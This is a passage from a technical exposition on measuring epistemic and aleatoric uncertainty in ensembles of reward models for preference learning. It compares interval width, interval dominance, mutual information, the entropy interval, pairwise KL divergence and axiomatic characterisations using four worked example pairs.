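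The aleatoric part, min(a, 1 − b), is a lower bound and can mislead on its own. It is 0 when the interval is [0, 1], even though nothing is then known about people's preferences. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reporting aleatoric uncertainty as the range of values that min(p, 1 − p) takes on the interval. For B, the range is 0.30 to 0.50, so people must disagree a good deal whichever member is right. For C, it is 0.05 to 0.45, so they may disagree a lot or very little.

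The two parts also have different scales, since the aleatoric part can't exceed 0.5 and the width can reach 1. Hüllermeier and colleagues concede that this is "a bit peculiar". They explain that someone who doesn't know p can't know how random the outcome is, but someone who knows p exactly can still face a random outcome.

### How the width depends on the number of members

The expected width grows with M, because a new member can widen the interval but never narrow it. The expected variance, computed with a divisor of M − 1, does not depend on M. The table gives the expected width for normally distributed predictions, in units of the standard deviation of the population of training runs. The other columns give the relative error of the width and of the standard deviation as estimates of spread.

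| Members, M | Expected width | Relative error of width | Relative error of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 37% | 36% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 26% | 24% |
| 20 | 3.73 | 20% | 16% |

For the same level of disagreement, the interval is about a third wider with ten members than with five. Widths from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a cutoff chosen for one size is wrong for another. Dividing the width by the expected value in the table approximately corrects for this. The correction assumes that the members' predictions are normally distributed, which fails for probabilities near 0 or 1.

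The width uses only two of the predictions, but in an ensemble of five it is barely noisier than the standard deviation as an estimate of spread. The difference becomes noticeable at around ten members and grows with ensemble size. This comparison assumes normally distributed predictions, and occasional extreme members would make the width compare less favorably.

In a small ensemble, the width limits the standard deviation to a narrow range. With two members, the standard deviation (dividing by M) is half the width, so the two measures rank pairs identically. With five, the standard deviation is between 0.32 and 0.49 times the width. It is lowest when the three inner members are halfway between the extremes, and highest when three members are at one extreme and two at the other, as in Pair D. So if one pair's interval is more than 1.55 times as wide as another's, its standard deviation is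 also larger. With ten members, the interval must be more than 2.24 times as wide to guarantee this.

The interval's growth with M is not a defect if [a, b] is treated as a set of possible values of p, because more members cover more of the possibilities and make the interval more likely to contain the true p. Suppose each member's prediction is equally likely to fall above or below the true p, independently of the others. The interval then misses p only if all M predictions fall on the same side, which has probability 2^(1 − M). That is 50% for two members, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten.

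These figures are optimistic because members that learn from the same comparisons tend to err in the same direction, and adding more members doesn't correct that. Testing whether the interval contains p requires many human labels per item. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) run such tests in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. They use image datasets with several annotators per image and count how often the observed distribution of labels lies inside the credal set. Methods whose sets contained this distribution more often also produced larger sets.

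Preference datasets with several labels per comparison would allow the same test, but the share of votes is only a rough estimate of p. With ten votes, its standard error can be as high as 0.16, so the share can fall outside a narrow interval that contains p.

### One faulty member

A single badly trained member can determine the width on every pair. González-García and colleagues showed this by adding an eleventh classifier, which always predicted the same class with certainty, to ten good classifiers for images of clothing and house numbers. The epistemic measure, which extends the width to many classes, was then near its maximum for almost every image. The few slightly lower scores belonged to images where the good classifiers assigned some probability to the eleventh's class, and so were less certain in their predictions. Discarding the images with the highest scores lowered accuracy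 on the rest.

Adding a sixth member that always predicts 1 has a similar effect on the four test pairs. The top of every interval becomes 1, and the widths become 0.52 for A, 0.70 for B and D, and 0.45 for C. Pair A now has a wider interval than C, even though the original members agree almost perfectly on A. In an ensemble this small, the constant prediction also distorts variance, which rises to 0.035 for A and 0.025 for C.

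Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025), in *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification*, offer a remedy in which the credal set leaves out the most unusual predictions. Credal ensembling has four steps:

1. Find a central prediction, the one with the smallest total distance to all the members. With squared distance this is their mean, and with absolute distance and two outcomes it is their median.
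2. Order the members by their distance from it.
3. Discard a fraction α of them, starting with the farthest.
4. Take the convex hull of the rest.

With the constant sixth member included, discarding the prediction with the largest squared distance from the mean on each pair gives widths of 0.04 for A, 0.40 for B and D, and 0.35 for C, which puts A back in last place. On Pair C this removes the wrong member, because its prediction of 0.55 is farther from the mean of 0.79 than the prediction of 1 is, but the mistake does little harm.

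The same procedure can also discard well-founded disagreement. In the original Pair D, without the faulty member, the mean is 0.46 and the two members at 0.7 are the farthest from it. Dropping one leaves the width at 0.4, but dropping both reduces it to 0, even though two of the five members disagreed strongly with the other three. For B, dropping two members still leaves a width of 0.2. With five members, α can change only in steps of a fifth, so the smallest possible trim removes half of a two-member minority.

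The evidence on whether trimming helps varies with the ensemble and the task. In a talk on the method, Nguyen (2024) reports results for random forests of 100 decision trees. The forests could answer with several labels when unsure, and the score gave full credit for a single correct label and 0.65 for a pair that included the correct one. With squared distance and α chosen by cross-validation, scores on six datasets ranged from 68 to 97 out of 100. Without trimming, they ranged from 15 to 71, and the score on one dataset with 11 classes fell from 86 to 18. At least one of the 100 trees nearly always makes an extreme prediction, so the untrimmed set excludes very little.

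Neural network ensembles have fewer members, and each member is more accurate. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses ten members and sets α to 0, because earlier studies found that value best for recognizing inputs unlike the training data. A single dissenting member may be the only sign of such an input.

Preference ensembles of five or ten members resemble the second case more than the first, so it seems better to look for faulty members directly than to remove whichever prediction is farthest from the others. If the order of the responses is random, a member that always predicts 1 is right on only about half of held-out comparisons, so an accuracy check would expose it.

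A stricter form of the same idea admits a model only if its relative likelihood is high enough. Relative likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the training labels divided by the probability the best model assigns to them. González-García and colleagues built their image ensembles with thresholds from 0.1 to 1, and included the faulty eleventh classifier only because they applied no threshold to it. For large preference datasets, the usual thresholds would be extremely strict. With 60,000 comparisons, a model with a relative likelihood of 0.1 has an average loss per comparison only 0.00004 higher than the best model's.

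### Accepting a preference only when every member agrees

An interval [a, b] also gives a decision rule. We accept that people prefer the first response only if a > 1/2, accept that they prefer the second only if b < 1/2, and otherwise accept neither. This is a case of interval dominance, in which one option beats another when its lower probability exceeds the other's upper probability. The first response has lower probability a and the second has upper probability 1 − a, so the first beats the second when a > 1 − a, or a > 1/2.

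In an ensemble, this means that all members must favor the same response. C passes, while A, B and D fail. B and C have equal widths, so no cutoff on the width could reproduce the rule. A cutoff on the total uncertainty can, because the total is below 0.5 in exactly the cases that pass.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply interval dominance to question answering. They train five LoRA adapters on one language model, varying the rank, learning rate, training sample and choice of adapted layers, and compute the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives each candidate answer. The system returns a single answer only if it dominates all the others. Otherwise it returns every undominated answer.

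Manchingal and colleagues' three language models committed to a single answer on 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When the researchers replaced the supporting text with misleading material, the models committed about twenty percentage points less often. The researchers also grouped answers by confidence and found that the share of correct answers fell inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups. Most of the misses were among the most confident answers, where the five adapters agreed slightly more than their accuracy justified.

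Interval dominance is usually the most cautious of the standard rules for credal sets. Two common alternatives are maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option beats it under every distribution in the set, and E-admissibility, which keeps any option that is best under at least one distribution. With only two responses, the choice of rule makes no difference, because all three reject the second response exactly when a > 1/2.

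The rule has no adjustable cutoff, but it becomes stricter as the number of members, M, grows. If people are evenly split and each member is independently and equally likely to lean either way, all members agree, and the rule accepts a preference, half the time with two members and 6% of the time with five. Similarly, Manchingal and colleagues found that as they added adapters, the system committed less often on conversational questions and was right more often when it did, with little further change beyond four.

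The same interval supports a stricter rule when a wrong answer is worse than a missed one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0. Manchingal and colleagues show that answering has a nonnegative worst-case expected value only if the answer's lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 1 this threshold is 1/2, which is equivalent to interval dominance except at exact ties. For κ = 4 it is 0.8, so Pair C, with a lower end of 0.55, no longer passes.

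A pair that fails the rule doesn't necessarily need more labels. Pair A fails because people seem to be evenly split, while pair B fails because the ensemble members disagree, so more labels are likely to move the whole interval to one side only for B. Anyone using the rule to clean or extend a preference dataset can use the interval widths of the rejected pairs to decide what to do with them.

### More than two outcomes

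Comparisons sometimes have more than two possible results, for example when annotators may declare a tie or must choose the best of four responses. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) state in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that interval width applies only to two classes. In their example, three weather forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, the chance of sun at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance of cloud at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The interval is 0.6 wide for rain and 0.5 for both sun and cloud, and it isn't obvious which number, or what combination of them, describes the whole forecast.

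With three outcomes, the credal set can be defined in more than one way. Wang and colleagues include every distribution whose probabilities fall within all three intervals, which gives a larger set than the convex hull of the forecasts. The two sets are identical when there are only two outcomes.

The generalized Hartley measure is still defined, but it sums over every nonempty subset of outcomes. There are 1,023 such subsets for ten outcomes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. González-García and colleagues give no Hartley results for their datasets with more than ten classes.

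Volume seems a natural substitute, since the length of an interval is its one-dimensional volume. Sale and colleagues examined it in a separate 2023 paper and, according to González-García and colleagues, found it of limited use with many classes. One problem is that the convex hull of M predictions has at most M − 1 dimensions, while the space of distributions over K outcomes has K − 1, so the hull has zero volume whenever there are fewer members than outcomes. For example, two members that predict (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) disagree almost completely, but the set between them is a line segment with no area.

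González-García and colleagues instead measure the greatest distance between any two distributions in the credal set. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. The greatest distance is always between two ensemble members, so an ensemble of five requires only ten comparisons. Their epistemic measure is half this distance, so that it never exceeds the total uncertainty. With two outcomes, the measure equals (b − a)/2. Adding twice this value to the aleatoric lower bound gives the total of Hüllermeier and colleagues.

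For any yes-or-no question about the outcome, such as "will it be either rain or sun?", the members' probabilities of "yes" span an interval from the lowest to the highest. The greatest total variation distance between members is the width of the widest such interval. With three outcomes, this is the widest of the three intervals for individual outcomes, which is 0.6 in the weather example. With four or more outcomes, the distance can be larger than any of the individual intervals. If one member gives four responses probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) of being the best and another gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), each individual interval is 0.2 wide. But the probability that the best response is one of the first two is 0.8 for one member and 0.4 for the other, so the distance is 0.4.

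On 59 tabular datasets with up to ten classes, González-García and colleagues rejected the most uncertain cases first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. This average was 86.8% with the distance-based measure and 87.1% with the generalized Hartley measure, a small difference given how much the results varied between datasets. Scoring a whole test set took 0.004 seconds on average with the distance-based measure and 8.7 seconds with the Hartley measure.

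## Mutual information and other entropy-based measures

Mutual information is the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers. It comes from splitting the entropy of a label, much as Var(p) comes from splitting its variance. It ranks the test pairs D, C, B, A, so it separates B from C, which tie on both interval width and the variance of probabilities. The entropy interval, another entropy-based measure, separates them far more sharply, but mostly for reasons unrelated to how much the ensemble members disagree.

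### Splitting the entropy of a label

Someone who trusts all the members equally will forecast the average prediction p̄, and for them the next label has an entropy of H(p̄). If they learned which member was right, the entropy would become H(p) for that member's prediction, which averages E[H(p)] over the members. The expected drop is the mutual information (MI) between the label and the choice of member:

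H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + MI.

The left side is the total uncertainty, E[H(p)] is the aleatoric part and MI is the epistemic part. MI is never negative because entropy is concave, which means the entropy of the members' average prediction is at least the average of their entropies. MI is zero only when all members agree, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half of them predict 0 and half predict 1.

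| Pair | Total, H(p̄) | Aleatoric, E[H(p)] | Epistemic, MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0000 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.727 | 0.084 |
| D | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.114 |

For a finite ensemble, MI is also an average distance between the members and their mean. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

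Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to whatever happened. KL(p‖q) is then the expected extra penalty for forecasting q when the true probability is p. Setting q to the average prediction and expanding the logarithms gives

KL(p‖p̄) = −H(p) − p log₂ p̄ − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p̄).

Averaging over the members turns p into p̄ in the last two terms, which then add up to H(p̄). So

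(1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄) = H(p̄) − E[H(p)] = MI.

This average is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the members' predictions, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. In Pair D, each of the three members at 0.3 has a divergence of 0.077 bits from the mean of 0.46, and each of the two at 0.7 has a divergence of 0.170 bits, so the average is 0.114 bits. Each minority member contributes more because the mean lies closer to the majority.

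### What one label reveals about the model

The use of MI in preference learning goes back to *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011), which uses it to choose which examples to label. The paper uses a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its possible parameters that is updated after every label. The method picks the example whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution the most.

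The information a label is expected to provide about the parameters is hard to compute directly, because the distribution over parameters can have a huge number of dimensions and must be updated separately for every candidate example and every possible answer. However, mutual information is symmetric, so this quantity equals the information the parameters would provide about the label. Houlsby and colleagues therefore computed it as H(p̄) − E[H(p)], which requires only the entropies of a yes-or-no outcome. The score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the predictions from individual parameter settings are confident, so they named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

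They extended it to preferences by assuming that each item has a hidden value and that a person compares two values after adding normally distributed noise to each. The preference probability then depends only on the difference between the values, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but with the normal distribution function Φ in place of σ. Houlsby and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble. It gives the gap between two items a normal distribution with some mean μ and variance s², from which they derived the approximation

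MI ≈ H(Φ(μ/√(s² + 1))) − C · exp(−μ²/(2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. For s² = 1, this gives 0.28 bits when the mean gap is 0 and 0.12 bits when it is 2. The model is equally unsure of the gap in both cases, but a label is worth less than half as much when the outcome is fairly predictable.

Pair D illustrates this symmetry. If its five members are equally plausible, there is a 60% chance that the true probability is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.7, and the entropy over these two values is 0.971 bits. If the next annotator prefers the first response, which has a probability of 0.46, the chance that 0.7 is right rises from 40% to 61%. If the annotator prefers the second response, it falls to 22%. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the remaining entropy is 0.857 bits. The label therefore removes 0.114 bits on average, which is the MI in the table.

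Wimmer and colleagues point out that Houlsby and colleagues used MI to reduce uncertainty about the model, whereas researchers now mostly use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning how little is known about one prediction. For choosing labels, 0.114 bits is the right value for Pair D, because a single noisy answer provides no more information than that. As a measure of ignorance it looks low, since the ensemble members disagree even about which response most people prefer, and 88% of that doubt would remain after one more label. MI also violates some of the axioms that researchers have proposed for measures of ignorance.

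### Why Pair C scores higher than Pair B

C's members are exactly as far apart as B's, but MI is 43% higher for C because MI is based on a logarithmic penalty. If the forecast is 0.5 and the truth is 0.7, as for one of B's outer members, the expected extra penalty is 0.12 bits. If the forecast is 0.75 and the truth is 0.95, the error is still 0.2 but the expected extra penalty is 0.21 bits. A squared penalty is the same for both errors, so Var(p) is the same for B and C.

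A second-order expansion of the entropy around p̄ gives a general rule. With natural logarithms, the second derivative of H(p) is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first-order term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero, which leaves

E[H(p)] ≈ H(p̄) − Var(p)/(2p̄(1 − p̄)),

and therefore

MI ≈ Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)).

This result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In bits, the approximation gives 0.058 for B, 0.077 for C and 0.112 for D. These values are all slightly too low but in the right order.

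The denominator contains p̄(1 − p̄), the total variance of the label, so MI in nats is roughly half the epistemic share of that variance. This share is larger for C (11%) than for B (8%) because C's labels are more predictable overall.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, used a similar expansion to explain why variance often works as a substitute for MI. They found that the leading term is a constant multiple of the variance. In the expansion around p̄, however, the factor depends on the average prediction. It is 2 at p̄ = 0.5, 2.7 at 0.75 and 10.5 at 0.95, so variance and MI are interchangeable only among pairs with similar average predictions.

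### Mutual information and the reward gap

Near a confident prediction, then, MI gives a spread in probabilities more weight than Var(p) does. But the same spread in probabilities there reflects a much larger spread in reward gaps. For a small spread, Var(p) ≈ (p(1 − p))² · Var(gap), and substituting this into the approximation for MI cancels one factor of p(1 − p):

MI ≈ p(1 − p) · Var(gap) / 2 nats.

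For a given variance of the reward gap, both MI and Var(p) are highest for near-even pairs, but Var(p) falls faster as pairs become less even because it contains the square of p(1 − p). For example, a two-member ensemble with reward gaps of −0.5 and 0.5 has higher MI and Var(p) than one with gaps of 2.5 and 3.5, although the variance of the gap is the same in both.

| Measure | Gaps −0.5 and 0.5 | Gaps 2.5 and 3.5 | Ratio |
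|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probabilities | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.92 and 0.97 | |
| Variance of the gap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| MI (bits) | 0.044 | 0.0081 | 5.4 |
| Variance of the probability | 0.0150 | 0.00054 | 28 |

MI thus lies between the two variances. Multiplying the formulas shows that it is about half the product of SD(p) and SD(gap). For test pairs B, C and D, this approximation gives 0.042, 0.068 and 0.081 nats, while the exact values are 0.041, 0.059 and 0.079. It is least accurate for C, whose gaps are the most spread out.

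MI also falls between the two variances in its sensitivity to a single confident member. When C's highest prediction rises from 0.95 to 0.99, MI grows by 33%, which is about twice the percentage increase in the variance of the probabilities and a fifth of that in the variance of the gaps.

The factor p(1 − p) has a statistical meaning of its own. It is the Fisher information of a label about the reward gap, which measures how tightly one answer constrains the gap. An annotator's choice between two nearly equal responses constrains it much more than a choice that almost everyone would make. The same factor appears in the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*, where it gives ambiguous comparisons more weight in calculating how well the data determine the reward. (The experiments drop these weights, because otherwise the whole sum would need recomputing after every update.)

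MI therefore suits questions about labels, while the gap variance is closer to what matters for a policy that receives the reward itself.

### The entropy interval

Entropy can also summarize a credal set. The entropy interval is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. With two outcomes and an interval [a, b] it takes only a few steps:

1. The highest entropy is 1 bit if the interval contains 1/2. Otherwise it is the entropy at the end nearer to 1/2.
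2. The lowest entropy is the entropy at the end farther from 1/2.
3. The entropy interval is the difference between them.

This gives 0.001 bits for A and 1 − H(0.3) = 0.12 bits for B and D. For C it gives H(0.55) − H(0.95) = 0.99 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, about six times as much as for B and D, for an interval of the same width.

Entropy is nearly flat around p = 1/2 and steep near 0 and 1. Its slope in bits is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is 0 at 0.5, −1.2 at 0.7 and −4.2 at 0.95. The width of the entropy interval can therefore depend more on where the members' predictions lie than on how far apart they are. Five members whose predictions run from 0.95 to 0.99 agree almost completely, but their entropy interval is 0.21 bits wide. B's is only 0.12 bits wide, even though its predictions span a range ten times as large.

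Hüllermeier and colleagues noticed the same oddity with coins. For the same number of tosses, the measure assigns more epistemic uncertainty to a heavily biased coin than to a fair one. In their model, five heads in ten tosses give the interval [0.42, 0.58] for the probability of heads, and nine heads give [0.75, 0.92]. These intervals are about equally wide, but the corresponding entropy intervals are 0.02 and 0.40 bits wide.

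On the scale of reward gaps, the entropy interval behaves almost opposite to MI. Entropy has slope −gap · p(1 − p) with respect to the gap, in nats, so for a small range of gaps on one side of zero, the entropy interval is about |gap| · p(1 − p) times the width of that range. It nearly vanishes for even pairs and peaks at a gap of about 1.5, where p is 0.82. Near-even pairs with real disagreement score close to the bottom on the entropy interval, although they score highest on both MI and the variance of probabilities.

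The entropy interval makes more sense as a measure of how unsure we are about the aleatoric uncertainty. B's members all imply that people disagree a good deal, with entropies between 0.88 and 1 bit, while C's members differ on whether people are almost evenly split or almost unanimous. This can be useful to know, for example when deciding how many annotators to ask, but uncertainty about how much people disagree is not the same as uncertainty about p.

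Wang and colleagues adopted the entropy interval for classifiers with many classes. In *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026) argue that this is also the setting where it should work best. With two classes, entropy depends on a single probability, so that probability's distance from 1/2 dominates the score. This effect is weaker with more classes, because entropy then depends on the whole set of probabilities. In their two-class tests, the entropy interval had almost no relation to the epistemic uncertainty they were trying to measure. Preference data normally have two outcomes, so the entropy interval is a poor choice for reward models.

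### Comparing members with one another

MI measures each member's distance from the average prediction. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the average as if it were the truth. In Pair D the average is 0.46, but every member predicts either 0.3 or 0.7, so if one of them is right, the average is wrong. They compare each member with every other member instead:

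K = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ).

This expected pairwise divergence is the sum of MI and the reverse mutual information, which swaps the arguments of the KL divergence:

K = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄) + (1/M) Σ KL(p̄‖pₘ).

| Pair | MI | Reverse MI | Pairwise divergence, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| B | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| C | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.191 |
| D | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.235 |

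All three measures rank the pairs the same way, and K is roughly twice MI. For reward models K also has a simple exact form. The reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and with natural logarithms the two divergences between any pair of members add up to

KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) + KL(pⱼ‖pᵢ) = (pᵢ − pⱼ)(gapᵢ − gapⱼ).

Averaging this over all pairs of members makes K equal to the covariance between the members' preference probabilities and their reward gaps.

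K has no upper limit because gaps have none, so one member with an extreme gap can raise K indefinitely, while MI stays below 1 bit. When C's highest prediction rises from 0.95 to 0.99, K grows by 68%, twice the percentage increase in MI. The matching total uncertainty, E[H(p)] + K, is the expected penalty when one randomly chosen member makes the forecast and another supplies the true probabilities, so it can exceed 1 bit even for a yes-or-no label. For B, it is 1.06 bits.

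In tests on photographs, K's advantage over MI depended on the kind of ensemble. Schweighofer and colleagues used each measure to separate ordinary images from naturally occurring ones that classifiers tend to get wrong, and scored the results by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. K scored 0.81 and MI 0.69 when the ensemble members shared every layer but the last, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 when the members were different pretrained networks. The shared-layer ensembles resemble multi-head reward models, so K may be worth trying there, although the experiments did not involve preferences.

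A later paper by the same group arranges such measures in a grid. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, ask which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown truth. In MI, a randomly chosen member predicts and the average stands in for the truth. In reverse MI these roles are swapped, and in K a random member plays each role. The grid also covers the case where one fixed model w makes all the predictions:

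(1/M) Σ KL(p_w‖pₘ).

This would fit a system in which one reward model supplies the rewards and the others only check it. On Pair D, the score is 0.20 bits if the model in use predicts 0.3 and 0.29 bits if it predicts 0.7, because more members contradict the second prediction.

The choice of measure made little difference in their tests with ten image classifiers. They calculated accuracy on the cases with the lowest measured uncertainty, varying the share included from half to all, and averaged the results. With predictions from a single network, average accuracy was 88.2% using the fixed-model measure and 88.1% using MI. With the ensemble's averaged predictions, it was 90.1% using MI, 89.8% using K and 89.5% using reverse MI. These last three measures ranked cases in nearly the same order on images like the training data, but agreed less on unfamiliar images.

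Reward ensembles often average rewards instead of probabilities, which calls for yet another version. The prediction is then σ of the mean gap, or 0.79 for Pair C, where the mean probability is 0.75. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure disagreement as the average divergence from this kind of pooled prediction to the members, which they call the geometric spread. It equals the average loss of the individual members minus the loss of the pooled prediction, whichever response the annotator prefers. For a reward ensemble it becomes

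(1/M) Σ log(1 + e^(gapₘ)) − log(1 + e^(mean gap)),

which is 0.062 bits for B, 0.100 for C and 0.121 for D. When members differ only slightly, it has the same leading term as MI, p(1 − p)Var(gap)/2.

### The effect of having few members

A small ensemble underestimates MI on average. If the members are independent draws from a larger population of possible training runs, the expected value is about (M − 1)/M times the population's MI, or about half for two members, 80% for five and 90% for ten. This happens because the members are closer to their own average than to the population's, which is also why a variance computed with a divisor of M is too low on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply by M/(M − 1) to make ensembles of different sizes comparable. They note that real ensemble members are generally not independent draws from one distribution, so the correction is only approximate.

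Suppose that 60% of all possible training runs predict 0.3 for some pair and 40% predict 0.7. The population's MI is then 0.114 bits, as for Pair D. An ensemble of two has a 48% chance of containing one run of each kind, in which case its MI is 0.119 bits. Otherwise both members make the same prediction and its MI is 0. The average is 0.057 bits, almost exactly half the population's value. With five members, the average rises to 0.092 bits, or 80% of the population's value.

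Multiplying by M/(M − 1) corrects the average but does not remove the noise. In this example, about 9% of five-member ensembles consist entirely of runs that agree, so their MI is 0 and stays 0 after the correction. Wimmer and colleagues note more generally that an ensemble of five to ten members will tend to miss the less common predictions, which affects the epistemic part in particular. For a fixed average prediction, MI is nearly proportional to Var(p), so its estimate also has most of the sampling error of a variance estimate.

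The correction for M also assumes that the population of training runs reflects what is unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes an experiment where this assumption fails. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats by construction, and training could not change it. Yet the MI of ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats later. Multiplying by 8/7 barely narrows the gap, because the networks had come to agree despite the remaining uncertainty.

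## Axioms and which measures satisfy them

Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a pair of responses, so we can't directly check which measure ranks the four test pairs correctly. A common substitute is to check the measures against axioms, which are properties that any reasonable measure should have. For intervals, six axioms determine a formula for total uncertainty. For second-order distributions, the best-known list of axioms distinguishes between the measures, but two of the axioms conflict in their strict forms, and some published results about the list are wrong.

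### Six axioms for intervals

Older axioms for credal sets are based on Shannon entropy and require, among other things, that the uncertainty of an exactly known probability equal its entropy and that the uncertainties of independent quantities add up. The highest entropy of any distribution in the set meets these requirements, but Hüllermeier and colleagues object that it reaches its maximum of 1 bit whenever the interval contains 1/2. Pairs A, B and D therefore all get 1 bit, as does the interval [0, 1]. They also doubt that additivity matters much for prediction. They doubt that entropy is the right starting point too, since it changes fastest near 0 and 1, whereas the best guess about what people prefer changes at 1/2.

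Their own axioms concern the total uncertainty U(a, b) of an interval [a, b]:

1. A certain outcome has no uncertainty, so U(0, 0) = U(1, 1) = 0.
2. Complete ignorance has an uncertainty of 1, so U(0, 1) = 1.
3. Swapping the two responses changes nothing, so U(a, b) = U(1 − b, 1 − a).
4. Moving both ends outward by the same distance always has the same effect, wherever the interval lies and however wide it already is.
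5. Moving an exactly known probability has an effect that depends only on how much closer to 1/2 it gets.
6. Shifting and widening are equally important. The largest effect of a shift by some distance equals the largest effect of moving both ends outward by that distance.

Only U(a, b) = min(1 − a, b) satisfies all six axioms. Hüllermeier and colleagues give a short proof in a supplement. Let μ be the midpoint of the interval and δ half its width, so that a = μ − δ and b = μ + δ.

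1. By the swapping axiom, it is enough to consider midpoints up to 1/2, because every other interval is the mirror image of one of these.
2. Widening by s and then by t is the same as widening by s + t. Since the effect depends only on the distance, it must be proportional to it, so an interval has c′δ more uncertainty than its midpoint alone.
3. The same reasoning applies to moving a known probability up from 0, where the uncertainty is 0. A known probability μ therefore has uncertainty cμ, and U = cμ + c′δ.
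4. The interval [0, 1] has μ = δ = 1/2 and an uncertainty of 1, so c + c′ = 2.
5. Equal importance means c = c′, so both are 1 and U = μ + δ = b. For midpoints above 1/2, the mirror image gives 1 − a. In both cases this is the smaller of b and 1 − a.

The step from "adds up" to "proportional" needs an assumption missing from the list. Requiring that uncertainty is never negative is enough, because the very irregular functions that add up in this way without being proportional all take negative values.

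The sixth axiom does more than its wording suggests. Without it, the other five allow a whole family of totals,

U(a, b) = (b − a) + c · min(a, 1 − b),

where c can be anything from 0 to 2 if widening must never reduce uncertainty. At c = 0 the total is simply the interval width, and a pair on which people are known to be evenly split has no uncertainty at all. At c = 2 that pair is as uncertain as one about which nothing is known. The sixth axiom sets c = 1, which puts the known even split halfway, at 0.5. Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that this is open to question. Ranking ignorance above a known even split makes sense as a description of knowledge, but less so for prediction, where an even split is already close to the worst case. The result also depends on measuring a widening by how far each end moves. If one measured it by the change in the full width, equal importance would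 give c = 2/3.

The theorem fixes the total but not how to divide it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In the proof, the total is written as μ + δ, which suggests an alternative to the division in use. The epistemic part could be half the width, and the aleatoric part min(μ, 1 − μ), the error rate of the best guess if the midpoint is correct. Pair B would then have an aleatoric part of 0.50 and an epistemic part of 0.20, instead of 0.30 and 0.40. Under either division the epistemic part is zero exactly when a = b, so the six axioms are not enough to choose between them. Using b − a as the epistemic part requires the separate argument that the generalized Hartley measure equals the width when there are two outcomes. Subtracting the width from the total then leaves min(a, 1 − b) as the aleatoric part.

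### Conditions for second-order distributions

Wimmer and colleagues proposed a list for second-order distributions, which also covers ensembles if each member gets equal weight:

- A0: Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the distribution puts all its weight on one value of p.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform distribution, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.
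- A3: Spreading the distribution out without changing its mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version) or always raises them (strict version).
- A4: Shifting the whole distribution so that its mean moves closer to 1/2 never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty (weak) or always raises them (strict).
- A5: Shifting the whole distribution without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

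In A3, spreading out a distribution means adding noise Z to each value, where Z averages zero whatever the value is. Sale and colleagues later added that Z must have nonzero variance, since otherwise the strict version would require uncertainty to increase even when the distribution hasn't changed. They also strengthened A1 so that epistemic uncertainty is zero if and only if all the weight is on one value.

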